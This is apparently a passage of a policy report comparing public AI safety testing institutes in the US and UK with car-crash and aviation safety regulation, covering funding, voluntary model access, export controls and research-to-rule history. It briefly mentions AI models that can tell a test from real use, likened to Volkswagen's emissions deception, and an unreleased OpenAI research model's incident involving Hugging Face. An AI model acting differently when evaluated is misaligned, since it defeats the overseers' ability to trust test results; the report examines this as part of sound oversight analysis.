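The bill's prospects are uncertain. None of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and this one will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Support from both parties in committee should help. But even if the bill passes, it would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

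Several proposals in Congress would also give the centre more work. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would require it to test every advanced model before release, and $20 million could then be less adequate than $10 million is now.

### Help from the companies

AI companies have offered to fill some of the gap in Britain, mostly with computing instead of cash. In October, Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for university-led safety research, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). That averages $50 million a year, five times CAISSI's budget. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College will use it to study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models, and defences against real attacks. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but Nvidia has not yet settled which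 ones or on what terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed £100 million in computing and model credits, which are prepaid use of its models. Anthropic committed up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical help. The government is putting in £100 million, so the two companies could supply twice as much as the state at face value, though the credits probably cost them less than that.

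None of this support goes to AISI, which limits the conflict of interest. The biosecurity lab will be an independent non-profit that looks for pathogens, and will not have to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe. Nvidia is a less awkward donor to safety researchers than a frontier developer would be, because the researchers will mostly study other companies' models, although those companies buy Nvidia's chips.

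The lab could still become dependent on its donors. It can spend OpenAI's credits only with OpenAI, so its scientists will probably build their tools around that company's models. When the credits run out, the lab will have to pay full price, rebuild the tools or ask OpenAI for more. That would make it hard for the lab to criticise its suppliers, even if they never asked it to stay quiet. The risk would be much greater for a testing institute that accepted the same help, because it would need the goodwill of the company whose faults it was supposed to report.

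The American centre has also depended on outsiders for staff. US law allows universities and foundations to pay people who work as full-time federal employees. Stanford paid Reich under this arrangement, and he says he cost the government nothing. Such loans bring in knowledge that a small institute can't afford, but they may end for reasons unrelated to its needs. Reich left after about ten months, partly because he was using up his sabbatical.

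Publicly owned computing would make safety researchers less reliant on donors if they received a reasonable share of it. Britain's 2025 spending plans included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

### Testing by consent

Even a well-funded institute can't examine a closed model before release if the developer refuses. The US government created its institute largely to run tests that companies had already agreed to, so the testing depended on company promises from the start. As Reich describes it, the Biden administration first negotiated voluntary access to new models and then set up a body to design and carry out the tests.

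If a government let every commitment lapse and relied on its institute alone, the institute could still test open-weight models thoroughly. It could also test closed models once they were on sale, as any customer can. But it would have to work with the safeguards on and without the developer's explanation of how they worked, and the developer could close its accounts for attacking them. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent showed that testing a released product can find serious flaws, but once a product is released, attackers can look for the same flaws.

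As far as outsiders can tell, the leading American developers have mostly kept their promises of access. Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn from the American arrangement by the time he left in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have let both institutes test models before release. But successful tests are much more visible than refusals, because an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has little reason to name one that turned it down or handed over a model too late for a proper test.

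Companies have good reasons to agree to outside testing. Reich thinks the original negotiation was easy because such testing lets a company credibly claim that it is not the only judge of its own work, and may help protect it if someone later sues over a disaster. He expected these incentives to survive the change of president.

The same incentives make the arrangement fragile. Reich often worried that people would mistake the institute's work for a certificate of safety, when it tested only for a narrow range of dangers. A company gains most from outside testing when the public makes that mistake and the results are mild or private. If an institute began publishing harsh findings before each launch, the company would gain less from taking part and might stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to cooperate after AISI published unflattering results, so the risk of companies withdrawing may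 be smaller than it looks. But neither has yet faced a public finding that threatened a major release.

### The June order and export controls

President Trump's June 2026 order made government access to models in the United States more formal by providing for voluntary review up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, but it is short for finding a weakness, waiting for a repair and attacking the new version. AISI's project with OpenAI on biological safeguards, for example, took about three months.

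The government also used export controls, a much stronger power that restricts what companies may supply to foreigners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

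CAISSI belongs to the same department. Developers now know that the department can force them to withdraw a model, so their consent to let the centre test the next one is less free than the word "voluntary" suggests. This pressure probably helps the testers get access to models.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a legal right of access. Lawmakers designed them to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and officials could use them against a model for reasons that have little to do with its safety. They do not entitle CAISSI to a version without safeguards or to a set amount of time to test it. A company that fears losing its product may also tell the testers less.

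The public has little chance of judging how well the arrangement works. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026), so outsiders can't easily learn what a developer must do to satisfy the government or what happens when testers find a problem.

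Britain could not easily copy the American approach, since it cannot use export controls on models that companies build in California. The European Commission has a right of access, but would probably use it mostly after a model's release. A law that only required developers to give public testers early access would be modest compared with the bills before Congress, and would be the smallest change that could end public testing's dependence on companies' promises.

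### Models that outsiders never see

Even a right to test models before release would not cover models that companies keep for internal use. Outside investigators could study what OpenAI's research model did to Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited them.

Safety researchers increasingly need unreleased models because the strongest systems may show new kinds of misbehaviour first. They also need to see how a developer trains its models. For example, Anthropic's experiment with flawed training exercises used material and methods that no university has.

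Unreleased models are also becoming research tools, and safety teams inside developers can use them. An academic working on the same problem with an older model may be slower, and the gap could widen as AI does more of the research.

AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles about every five months. At that rate, outside researchers who study an open model are working with one that can handle tasks roughly 40% to 60% as long as the best closed model can. The gap would be larger if unreleased models were included.

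Obernolte worries that advanced research will end up "behind closed doors" at large companies because only they can afford the computing. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 for his bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, on the same day it approved his bill on the American centre. The resource began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing and data. It would help a university train its own model but would not let anyone there examine OpenAI's models.

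Some useful work, such as AISI's experiments with filtering training data, needs no special access. But someone still has to check that a remedy that works on a weaker model also works on a stronger one, and at present only the developer can run that check or allow others to. The assessors OpenAI has begun to place inside the company all come from private organisations.

### Who directs the testers

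CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November the Associated Press described this turnover and found that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped.

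Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become informally involved in running the centre, and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before. The accounts differ in detail and rely on unnamed officials, but in both, control is moving towards the White House.

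Critics fear that officials could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press reported no case of this, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one while the centre publishes nothing.

Keeping an institute's report private does harm even if nobody has interfered, because rival developers cannot use it to fix the same fault and the public cannot learn from it that a company has broken a promise.

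Others argue that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit. A White House official told The Information that the centre was moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and warnings are of little use unless they reach people who can act on them. Kratsios was already helping to manage the centre when he told Congress that it needed more resources, but in November its budget was still $10 million.

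The officials closest to the centre have other aims. Trump has given Jay Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the job of coordinating efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. An official with that job has a reason to want a powerful American model on the market, even when the testers have doubts about it.

AISI is at least as close to power. It was a directorate of the science ministry until July 2026, when Burnham broke up the ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Until the end of September, Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

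| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget before any increase | $10 million | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Cabinet Office |
| Own legal power to obtain a closed model | None | None |
| Public reports in autumn 2026 | Stopped | Continuing |

AISI still publishes, and Burnham himself released the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, so closeness to the head of government doesn't by itself explain why CAISSI has gone quiet.

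However, the letter was not a hard test of AISI's independence, because its warning supported what Burnham was about to tell MPs. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a harder test. The Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, so AISI might have to report that a model its own department had chosen was unsafe.

The British government has not carried out its pledge to establish AISI in law, so no law would protect the institute if ministers objected to its work. Burnham could move it to another department with an announcement. H.R. 9363 would give the American centre a stronger legal basis, but a statute protects independence only if it covers matters such as who can dismiss the director and whether the institute must publish its results.

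British politicians and journalists are also debating whether AISI suits the job people now expect of it. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was "still fit for purpose". She credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Companies might share less with AISI if it openly supported those calls, but if it stayed out of the argument, MPs could reasonably ask why the country relies on an institute that needs companies' permission for access.

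## Car safety: public crash research, voluntary agreements and federal standards

The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can crash-test a car without the carmaker's permission, because it can buy one from a dealer. People who want the government to test AI often cite NHTSA as a model. In November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that contrasted NHTSA's crash tests, published results and national standards with the voluntary testing of AI models. But carmakers have had legal duties since 1966, so research was never the only thing making cars safer.

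### From crash research to recall

Congress gave the government power over car safety in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. That act and a few later laws provide the legal basis for each step between a laboratory finding and the repair of a dangerous car.

| Step | What happens | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers record real crashes, crash cars in laboratories and work out what injures people | 1966 act |
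| Ratings | NHTSA publishes test results so that buyers can compare cars | A 1972 law on consumer information; a 2005 law put the ratings on new cars' window labels |
| Standard | NHTSA sets a minimum that every new car must meet | 1966 act |
| Checking | The maker certifies its own cars; NHTSA buys some and tests them | 1966 act |
| Recall | The maker tells owners about a dangerous defect and repairs it free of charge | 1966 act for the warning; 1974 amendments for the free repair |

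American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, without needing officials' approval before a car goes on sale. Officials can fine the maker or order a recall if the certificate turns out to be wrong. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter, as it would require approval before the release of an advanced AI model.

The 1966 act also requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA therefore needs a test that different laboratories can repeat before it can set a standard, and developing that test takes research.

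The government pays for much of the evidence about real crashes. NHTSA has kept a record of every fatal crash on American roads since 1975, and since 1979 it has had investigators study a sample of other crashes in detail.

Industry supplied some of the most important crash-test equipment. In the 1970s, General Motors developed the Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal crash tests, basing it partly on a dummy it had made under a government contract. NHTSA accepted the Hybrid III for its own tests in 1986.

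Insurers pay for crashes, so they save money when cars become safer. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs its own tests, publishes ratings and presses for stricter rules.

### Counting the lives saved

Kahane (2015) estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for NHTSA, that seat belts, airbags, stronger doors and other vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The number of lives saved each year rose from 115 to 27,621 over that period.

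NHTSA had already evaluated the technologies one at a time, usually by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received the technology. Kahane started with the people who died in modern cars and worked backwards, calculating how many more would have died without each technology. In one of his examples, 381 drivers wearing seat belts die in frontal collisions with other vehicles:

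| Technology removed | Reduction in deaths it provides | Deaths without it | Lives it saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 381 | |
| Airbag | 25.3% | 510 | 129 |
| Three-point seat belt | 42% | 879 | 369 |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 1,000 | 121 |

The three technologies together save 619 drivers out of 1,000. Nobody can identify those 619, and Kahane calls the assumption that they exist a "leap of faith". He adds that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people.

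The total counts lives saved by safety technologies, including equipment that carmakers installed before a standard required it and some that no standard ever required. For example, carmakers generally improved their door locks in the 1960s to meet industry standards, which the government later adopted. Better locks account for 42,135 of the lives saved.

Seat belts account for 54% of the total, but they save only people who wear them. The number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because states began to require people to wear the belts that millions of cars had contained for years. Similarly, in July 2026 OpenAI had monitoring software but had not switched it on for the tests that went wrong.

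Federal standards therefore deserve a large share of the credit, but Kahane's method cannot show how large. Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81%, and Kahane attributes about half of that drop to safer vehicles and the rest to other factors, including better roads, better medicine and fewer young drivers.

### Crash ratings

Crash ratings are the best evidence that research can change products without legally forcing companies to change them. NHTSA began publishing test results for new cars in 1979. It ran the frontal test at 35 mph, while the federal standard required protection only at 30 mph. A crash at 35 mph involves 36% more energy than one at 30, so a car could meet the standard and still get a poor published result.

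Carmakers changed their vehicles in response to the ratings. Kahane counts these changes as voluntary and credits them with saving the lives of belted people in cars that did not yet have airbags. NHTSA's evaluations found no such effect for pickup trucks, vans and SUVs.

Some makers also reinforced only the side of the car that was tested. In 2012 IIHS began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier, as it might hit a tree. Many models did badly, and makers strengthened them. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating for the driver's side, and only one protected the passenger well enough to earn it again. IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side too.

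Ratings also left some new vehicles without safety technology. NHTSA found that while electronic stability control, which helps a skidding car stay on course, was part of the ratings, only about 70% of new vehicles had it. The figure was about the same for technology that shows the driver what is behind the car. NHTSA later required both.

A safety rating leads carmakers to improve their cars without a law when a good score brings in more profit than the redesign costs. This is often the case for belts and airbags, because buyers care about their own safety. NHTSA was less confident that ratings would lead carmakers to adopt braking systems that protect pedestrians, who do not choose the car.

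Insurers have had some success in getting carmakers to protect people outside the car. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and added it to the requirements for its safety awards. A carmaker that wanted to advertise the award had to protect pedestrians, even if its customers hadn't asked for it. AI raters could similarly withhold their top grade from any model with weak safeguards against helping users make a pathogen. This would have the most influence over developers that sell to cautious businesses and the least over those that give their models away.

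### Airbags

Airbags show how slowly a useful technology can spread without a legal requirement. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but the law did not require airbags in all new cars until September 1997.

In 1972, a federal court sent back NHTSA's rule requiring automatic protection (airbags or self-fastening seat belts) because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. NHTSA solved that problem in 1973 by adopting a dummy design from General Motors.

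The remaining delay was mostly political. Successive transport secretaries postponed, ordered and rescinded the requirement. When the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981, the insurer State Farm and others sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not justified its decision.

A new rule followed in 1984, but it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers therefore campaigned for these laws. Too few states passed laws that met the conditions, so the rule survived, but the campaign helped cause the sharp rise in lives saved after 1984. Congress required airbags specifically in 1991.

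Frontal airbags had saved 42,856 lives by the end of 2012, according to Kahane. More research in the 1970s would probably not have saved many people sooner, because carmakers already knew how to build airbags and chose not to install them.

Opponents of a fast airbag mandate were partly right. Early airbags could kill a child in the front seat, and carmakers had to redesign them in the late 1990s. But the danger became clear mainly because so many cars had airbags by then, so leaving the choice to carmakers for longer would have delayed both that discovery and the benefits of airbags.

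### The emergency braking promise

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It is the closest parallel to the AI commitments because carmakers first adopted it widely under a voluntary agreement. In March 2016, IIHS and NHTSA announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market had promised to fit it to nearly all new cars and light trucks (IIHS, 2016).

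The promise was much easier to check than most of the promises AI companies have made. It had:

- a number, 95% of each maker's vehicles;
- deadlines, with the main one in 2023 and a later one for heavier vehicles;
- a minimum performance in an existing track test;
- yearly figures from each maker in a public file;
- outside monitors, including the testing organisation Consumer Reports.

Earlier research made the voluntary agreement on emergency braking possible. NHTSA had studied the technology since the 1990s, and IIHS already had a test that carmakers could refer to. The six companies in the White House accord on AI also have deadlines, but they have no agreed test of whether their controls work.

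By August 2020, ten of the 20 carmakers had put automatic emergency braking in more than 95% of their new vehicles, though five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that all 20 had reached the target for lighter vehicles by the 2023 deadline. In the final year, General Motors went from 73% to 98% and Porsche from 70% to 96%. These late increases suggest that the deadline affected the slower companies.

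Stellantis met the final goal in 2026 by fitting automatic braking to all its pickups and vans between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The commitment let automakers count their heavy and light vehicles together, so General Motors met the overall threshold in 2023 with automatic braking on only 6% of its heavier vehicles.

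MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, linked vehicle records to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models.

The benefit for people outside the car was much smaller. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. Nine manufacturers supplied data for the study, a rare case of competitors helping the government measure their own products.

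MITRE measured the effect of the brakes, not the effect of the agreement to fit them. Some carmakers would have fitted them without the agreement, and NHTSA's ratings began to cover emergency braking with the 2018 model year. In 2016 NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

That estimate assumed the government would otherwise have started on a regulation, and the promise may have made regulation less likely. In January 2017 NHTSA rejected a petition from consumer groups for a braking standard, partly because it expected the promise and the ratings to bring results sooner. Congress ordered a standard in 2021.

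### What the promise left out

The minimum performance required was low. A car passed if it could slow by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph hits with 36% of its original energy, so a crash that would have injured someone might only dent the car. A car that slows from 62 to 52 mph still hits with 70% of its original energy.

The promise set no requirement for crashes above 25 mph, where most deaths and injuries happen, and it did not cover pedestrians. Some makers went well beyond the minimum, but Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* describes performance among new models as "uneven". All 20 makers complied, so the weakness was entirely that the promise required too little.

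| | NHTSA's ratings | The 2016 promise | The 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the brakes must do | Pass NHTSA's tests with a vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in two | Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph; avoid pedestrians by day and night in set tests |
| Share of new vehicles | About 65% passed in 2022 | About 90% had some system in 2022 | All, from the deadline |
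| If a maker falls short | A worse rating | Bad publicity | Fines and recalls |

NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. The agency wrote that voluntary measures should "supplement rather than substitute for" its standards. After several years of both the ratings and the voluntary agreement, it concluded that neither would ensure brakes good enough to prevent the most serious crashes.

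The standard also shows how slow binding rules can be. Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider and won only small changes. It then sued in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since that February, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

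On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. NHTSA explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final change.

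Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay of the automatic emergency braking rule unnecessary. It notes that some form of the technology is already in 90% of new cars and that 39,254 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2024.

Both sides can cite NHTSA's own tests. In 2024 the agency reported that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid a collision at speeds above those in its existing tests. This is some evidence that the standard was achievable, but it does not show that every maker's cars could avoid collisions at 62 mph, or do so reliably in the dark. If NHTSA's estimate of the benefits is right, selling cars without the required brakes for two more years would lead to about 720 additional deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The true figure should be lower, because many makers will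 improve their brakes before they have to.

The 2016 promise therefore brought basic automatic emergency braking to nearly all new light vehicles at least six years before the law will require a better version. Supporters of company commitments can fairly claim this as a success. It depended on a mature technology, a test that others had already developed, and a product whose buyers benefit directly. The promise still left the hardest part of the problem to the federal standard.

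### What AI has and lacks

AI has some of what makes car testing work, though less for the most serious dangers.

**An agreed measure of injury.** Car researchers can turn what happens to a dummy into a number that predicts harm. For the head, they use:

HIC = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *a*^2.5

Here *a* is the head's average deceleration between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, in multiples of gravity (g). Testers choose the interval of up to 15 thousandths of a second that gives the highest score. The federal limit for a dummy the size of an average man is 700, so a car passes if the head decelerates at a steady 60 g for the full interval, which scores about 418, but fails at 80 g, which scores about 859. Researchers based the scale on injury experiments, many of them on cadavers.

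Researchers have good measures of some AI abilities, such as the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, but nobody knows how many more real break-ins to expect when that length doubles. A regulator could probably write an objective test of hacking ability today, but could not yet write one for whether a model will consistently do what its developers intend.

NHTSA can buy one car, crash it, and learn about hundreds of thousands of nearly identical ones. Open-weight AI models suit this kind of testing even better, because a tester can download an exact copy that will never change. Closed models are harder to test because the developer can change them overnight, and an agency cannot buy the models that companies keep for internal use.

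A car's structure also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but software may not. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Engineers had to design that deception deliberately, whereas some AI models can already distinguish a test from real use though nobody intended them to.

Suppose 100 people die in cars without a new safety technology and 75 die in an equal number of cars with it. That difference is barely large enough to rule out chance, so researchers need data on well over a hundred deaths to show that a technology works, even if it prevents a quarter of deaths. With decades of data, NHTSA had completed 82 such evaluations by 2014.

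AI has had only a handful of serious public incidents, too few for this kind of analysis, but researchers can study near misses instead. Developers have far more detailed records of near misses than carmakers had of crashes, but outsiders need permission to see them. CAISSI has little money and has stopped publishing, so it cannot build a public record on its own.

Partial adoption also helps more with car safety than with preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons. If 90% of cars have good brakes, most of the crashes that good brakes can prevent will be avoided. A promise that covers nearly the whole AI market can still fail, because the least careful developer sets the level of protection against these weapons.

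Closed AI models are easier to repair after release than cars or open-weight models. New car technology spreads only as people replace their cars. In 2012, every new car had electronic stability control, but only about 20% of the cars on the road did. By contrast, OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for all its users within one business day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version just as quickly, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

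## Aviation safety: public research, shared incident data and certification

NHTSA both researches car safety and writes the rules. In American aviation, separate agencies do these jobs, which makes it easier to see how much research achieves before its results become mandatory.

| Body | What it does | Its legal power |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Researches hazards and remedies; collects confidential reports of near misses | None over airlines or manufacturers |
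| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Writes safety rules; certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots | Can fine, ground aircraft and revoke an airline's right to fly |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigates accidents and recommends changes | Can demand evidence, but not the changes it recommends |
| Airlines and manufacturers | Build, maintain and fly the aircraft | None; they need FAA certificates to operate |

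The FAA must certify a new airliner design before the plane can carry passengers, whereas carmakers certify their own cars. The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them.

### What researchers knew before Delta 191

Wind shear is a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. The most dangerous form for an airliner comes from a microburst, a narrow column of sinking air that spreads out when it reaches the ground. A plane that flies through one while coming in to land first meets a headwind, which raises its airspeed, so the pilot reduces power. Seconds later the plane enters the sinking air and then a tailwind, which takes away the airspeed it needs to stay up.

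This happened to Delta Flight 191 on 2 August 1985 as it approached Dallas/Fort Worth. The plane came down about 6,000 feet short of the runway, hit a car and two water tanks, and broke apart. The crash killed 137 people, including the driver of the car.

Researchers came to measure this danger with a single number, the F-factor:

*F* = *h*/*g* + *w*/*V*

Here *h* is the rate at which the plane loses headwind, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *w* is the speed of the sinking air and *V* is the plane's airspeed. *F* is roughly the extra thrust a plane needs to hold its speed and path, as a fraction of its weight. An airliner at full power typically has between 0.1 and 0.2 to spare. In one ten-second stretch, Flight 191 lost 25 knots of headwind in air sinking at roughly 24 feet per second, which gives an *F* of about 0.23. Its engines were near idle for the first six of those seconds.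 The crew got through that stretch, but more violent gusts followed.

Scientists already understood much of this. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Theodore Fujita of the University of Chicago had identified microbursts, although other meteorologists believed downdrafts weakened before reaching the ground. In 1982 researchers studied microbursts near Denver with Doppler radar, which measures how fast rain and other particles are moving. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1011*, an account of the crash, describes this radar as mature by 1985, but airports did not yet have it. The FAA had also approved a warning device for aircraft, but few carried one. Since 1964, wind shear had contributed to more than 30 accidents and incidents that killed over 500 people.

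After the crash, the NTSB repeated its earlier recommendations and urged the aviation community to turn 10 to 15 years of research into "tangible benefits for aviation safety". Neglect does not explain all of the delay, since in 1983 the National Academies had expected airport radars to take five to seven years and sensors on aircraft at least seven to ten.

### The research and the 1988 rule

NASA and the FAA began a joint research programme in 1986. NASA fitted a Boeing 737 with radar and infrared sensors and flew it through about 70 microbursts over two years, starting with weak ones. Companies that wanted to sell detectors followed the work closely. NASA's *Wind Shear Accident Was Catalyst for Technology* reports that the results gave the FAA a basis for certifying the new systems, which were available within two to three years of the programme's end.

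In September 1988, before the research was finished, the FAA required airlines to equip their turbine-powered aircraft with a wind shear warning and guidance system, a detection and avoidance system, or an approved combination of the two. It also required flight training in how to escape wind shear. Electronic Design's *Making The Skies Safer* gives 1993 as the deadline for the equipment, with exemptions until the end of 1995 for American, Northwest and Continental. In November 1994, a Continental flight became the first commercial flight with a system that could warn pilots of wind shear up to 90 seconds ahead, according to NASA (1998).

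Without the rule, the research would probably still have saved some lives, because better training is fairly cheap. On 11 July 1988, two months before the FAA issued the equipment rule, four United flights in a row met microbursts on their way into Denver, and each crew abandoned the landing. But airlines would probably have been slower to buy equipment, since few airliners carried the approved warning device in 1985. The rule also assured manufacturers of customers for better detectors.

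Without the research, airlines could have complied only by installing reactive devices, which warn pilots after the plane has entered wind shear. USAir Flight 1016 carried one that gave no warning when the plane flew into a microburst at Charlotte in July 1994, and 37 people died.

The FAA could install airport radar at public expense without imposing a rule on the airlines. Even so, the 45 airports most at risk did not all have it until 1997. In 1990, after an interim radar programme was cancelled, the NTSB was still pressing the FAA for a stopgap. A government can therefore be slow to adopt its own research even when no company is obstructing it.

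Twenty-five years after the Delta crash, NASA wrote that better detectors, radar and training had "virtually eliminated" wind shear accidents among US airliners. The FAA lists four fatal wind shear accidents between 1973 and 1985. At that rate, the chance of going 15 years without another would be about 1%. The three improvements arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how many lives each one saved. Some danger remains because radar cannot detect wind shear in air with too few particles.

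The FAA's 1988 rule set a duty and a deadline but allowed several technologies, including some that researchers were still developing. The rule is a useful answer to the argument that governments should wait until the science is settled, although its flexibility also allowed the kind of device that failed at Charlotte.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same hill for the same reason. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

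The FAA set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names, keeps individual reports confidential and publishes the lessons.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System after he mistakenly entered controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, and he believed he had permission. NASA protected his identity, and he received limited immunity from punishment. The immunity covers inadvertent violations, not crimes, and a pilot must normally file a report within ten days.

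This is strong evidence that people will disclose mistakes voluntarily if they trust whoever receives the report. But pilots value the immunity because the FAA can otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. The reports also can't show how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997, after 13 major accidents in 30 months had killed 841 people. A White House commission had called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. CAST was voluntary, but each member sent senior officials who could commit their organization to specific actions.

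Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, explains the method in AeroSafety World (2007). For accidents in which pilots unknowingly flew a working plane into the ground, it went as follows:

1. A team reconstructed the events in ten well-documented crashes.
2. It listed 106 possible remedies and scored how well each would have worked.
3. A second team asked whether each remedy was practical, affordable and quick enough to introduce.
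4. CAST chose the best and agreed on who would do what, by when and at what cost.
5. A permanent group tracked the work and estimated how much risk it had removed.

CAST repeated this for other kinds of accident and had completed 40 of its 65 projects by October 2007. It expected to spend $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year by avoiding accidents.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* records one death in 1998 and three in 2008, so the fall in risk does not correspond to a fall in deaths between those two years.

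*Fatality Risk Overview*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, explains how analysts calculate "fatality risk". They add up the share of people on board who died in each accident, then divide the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the plane. Between 1987 and 2000, US airlines had the equivalent of 43.9 crashes with no survivors in about 118 million departures, or 3.7 for every ten million.

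The FAA does not show how it calculated the 83%. CAST's earlier estimate, a 73% reduction by September 2007, came partly from a model of how much its projects would have reduced the risk of past accidents, and the 83% may come from a similar calculation. The 83% also appears in the airline trade association's nomination of CAST for an aviation award, which NASA quotes. The airlines belonged to CAST, so the nomination was not an independent endorsement.

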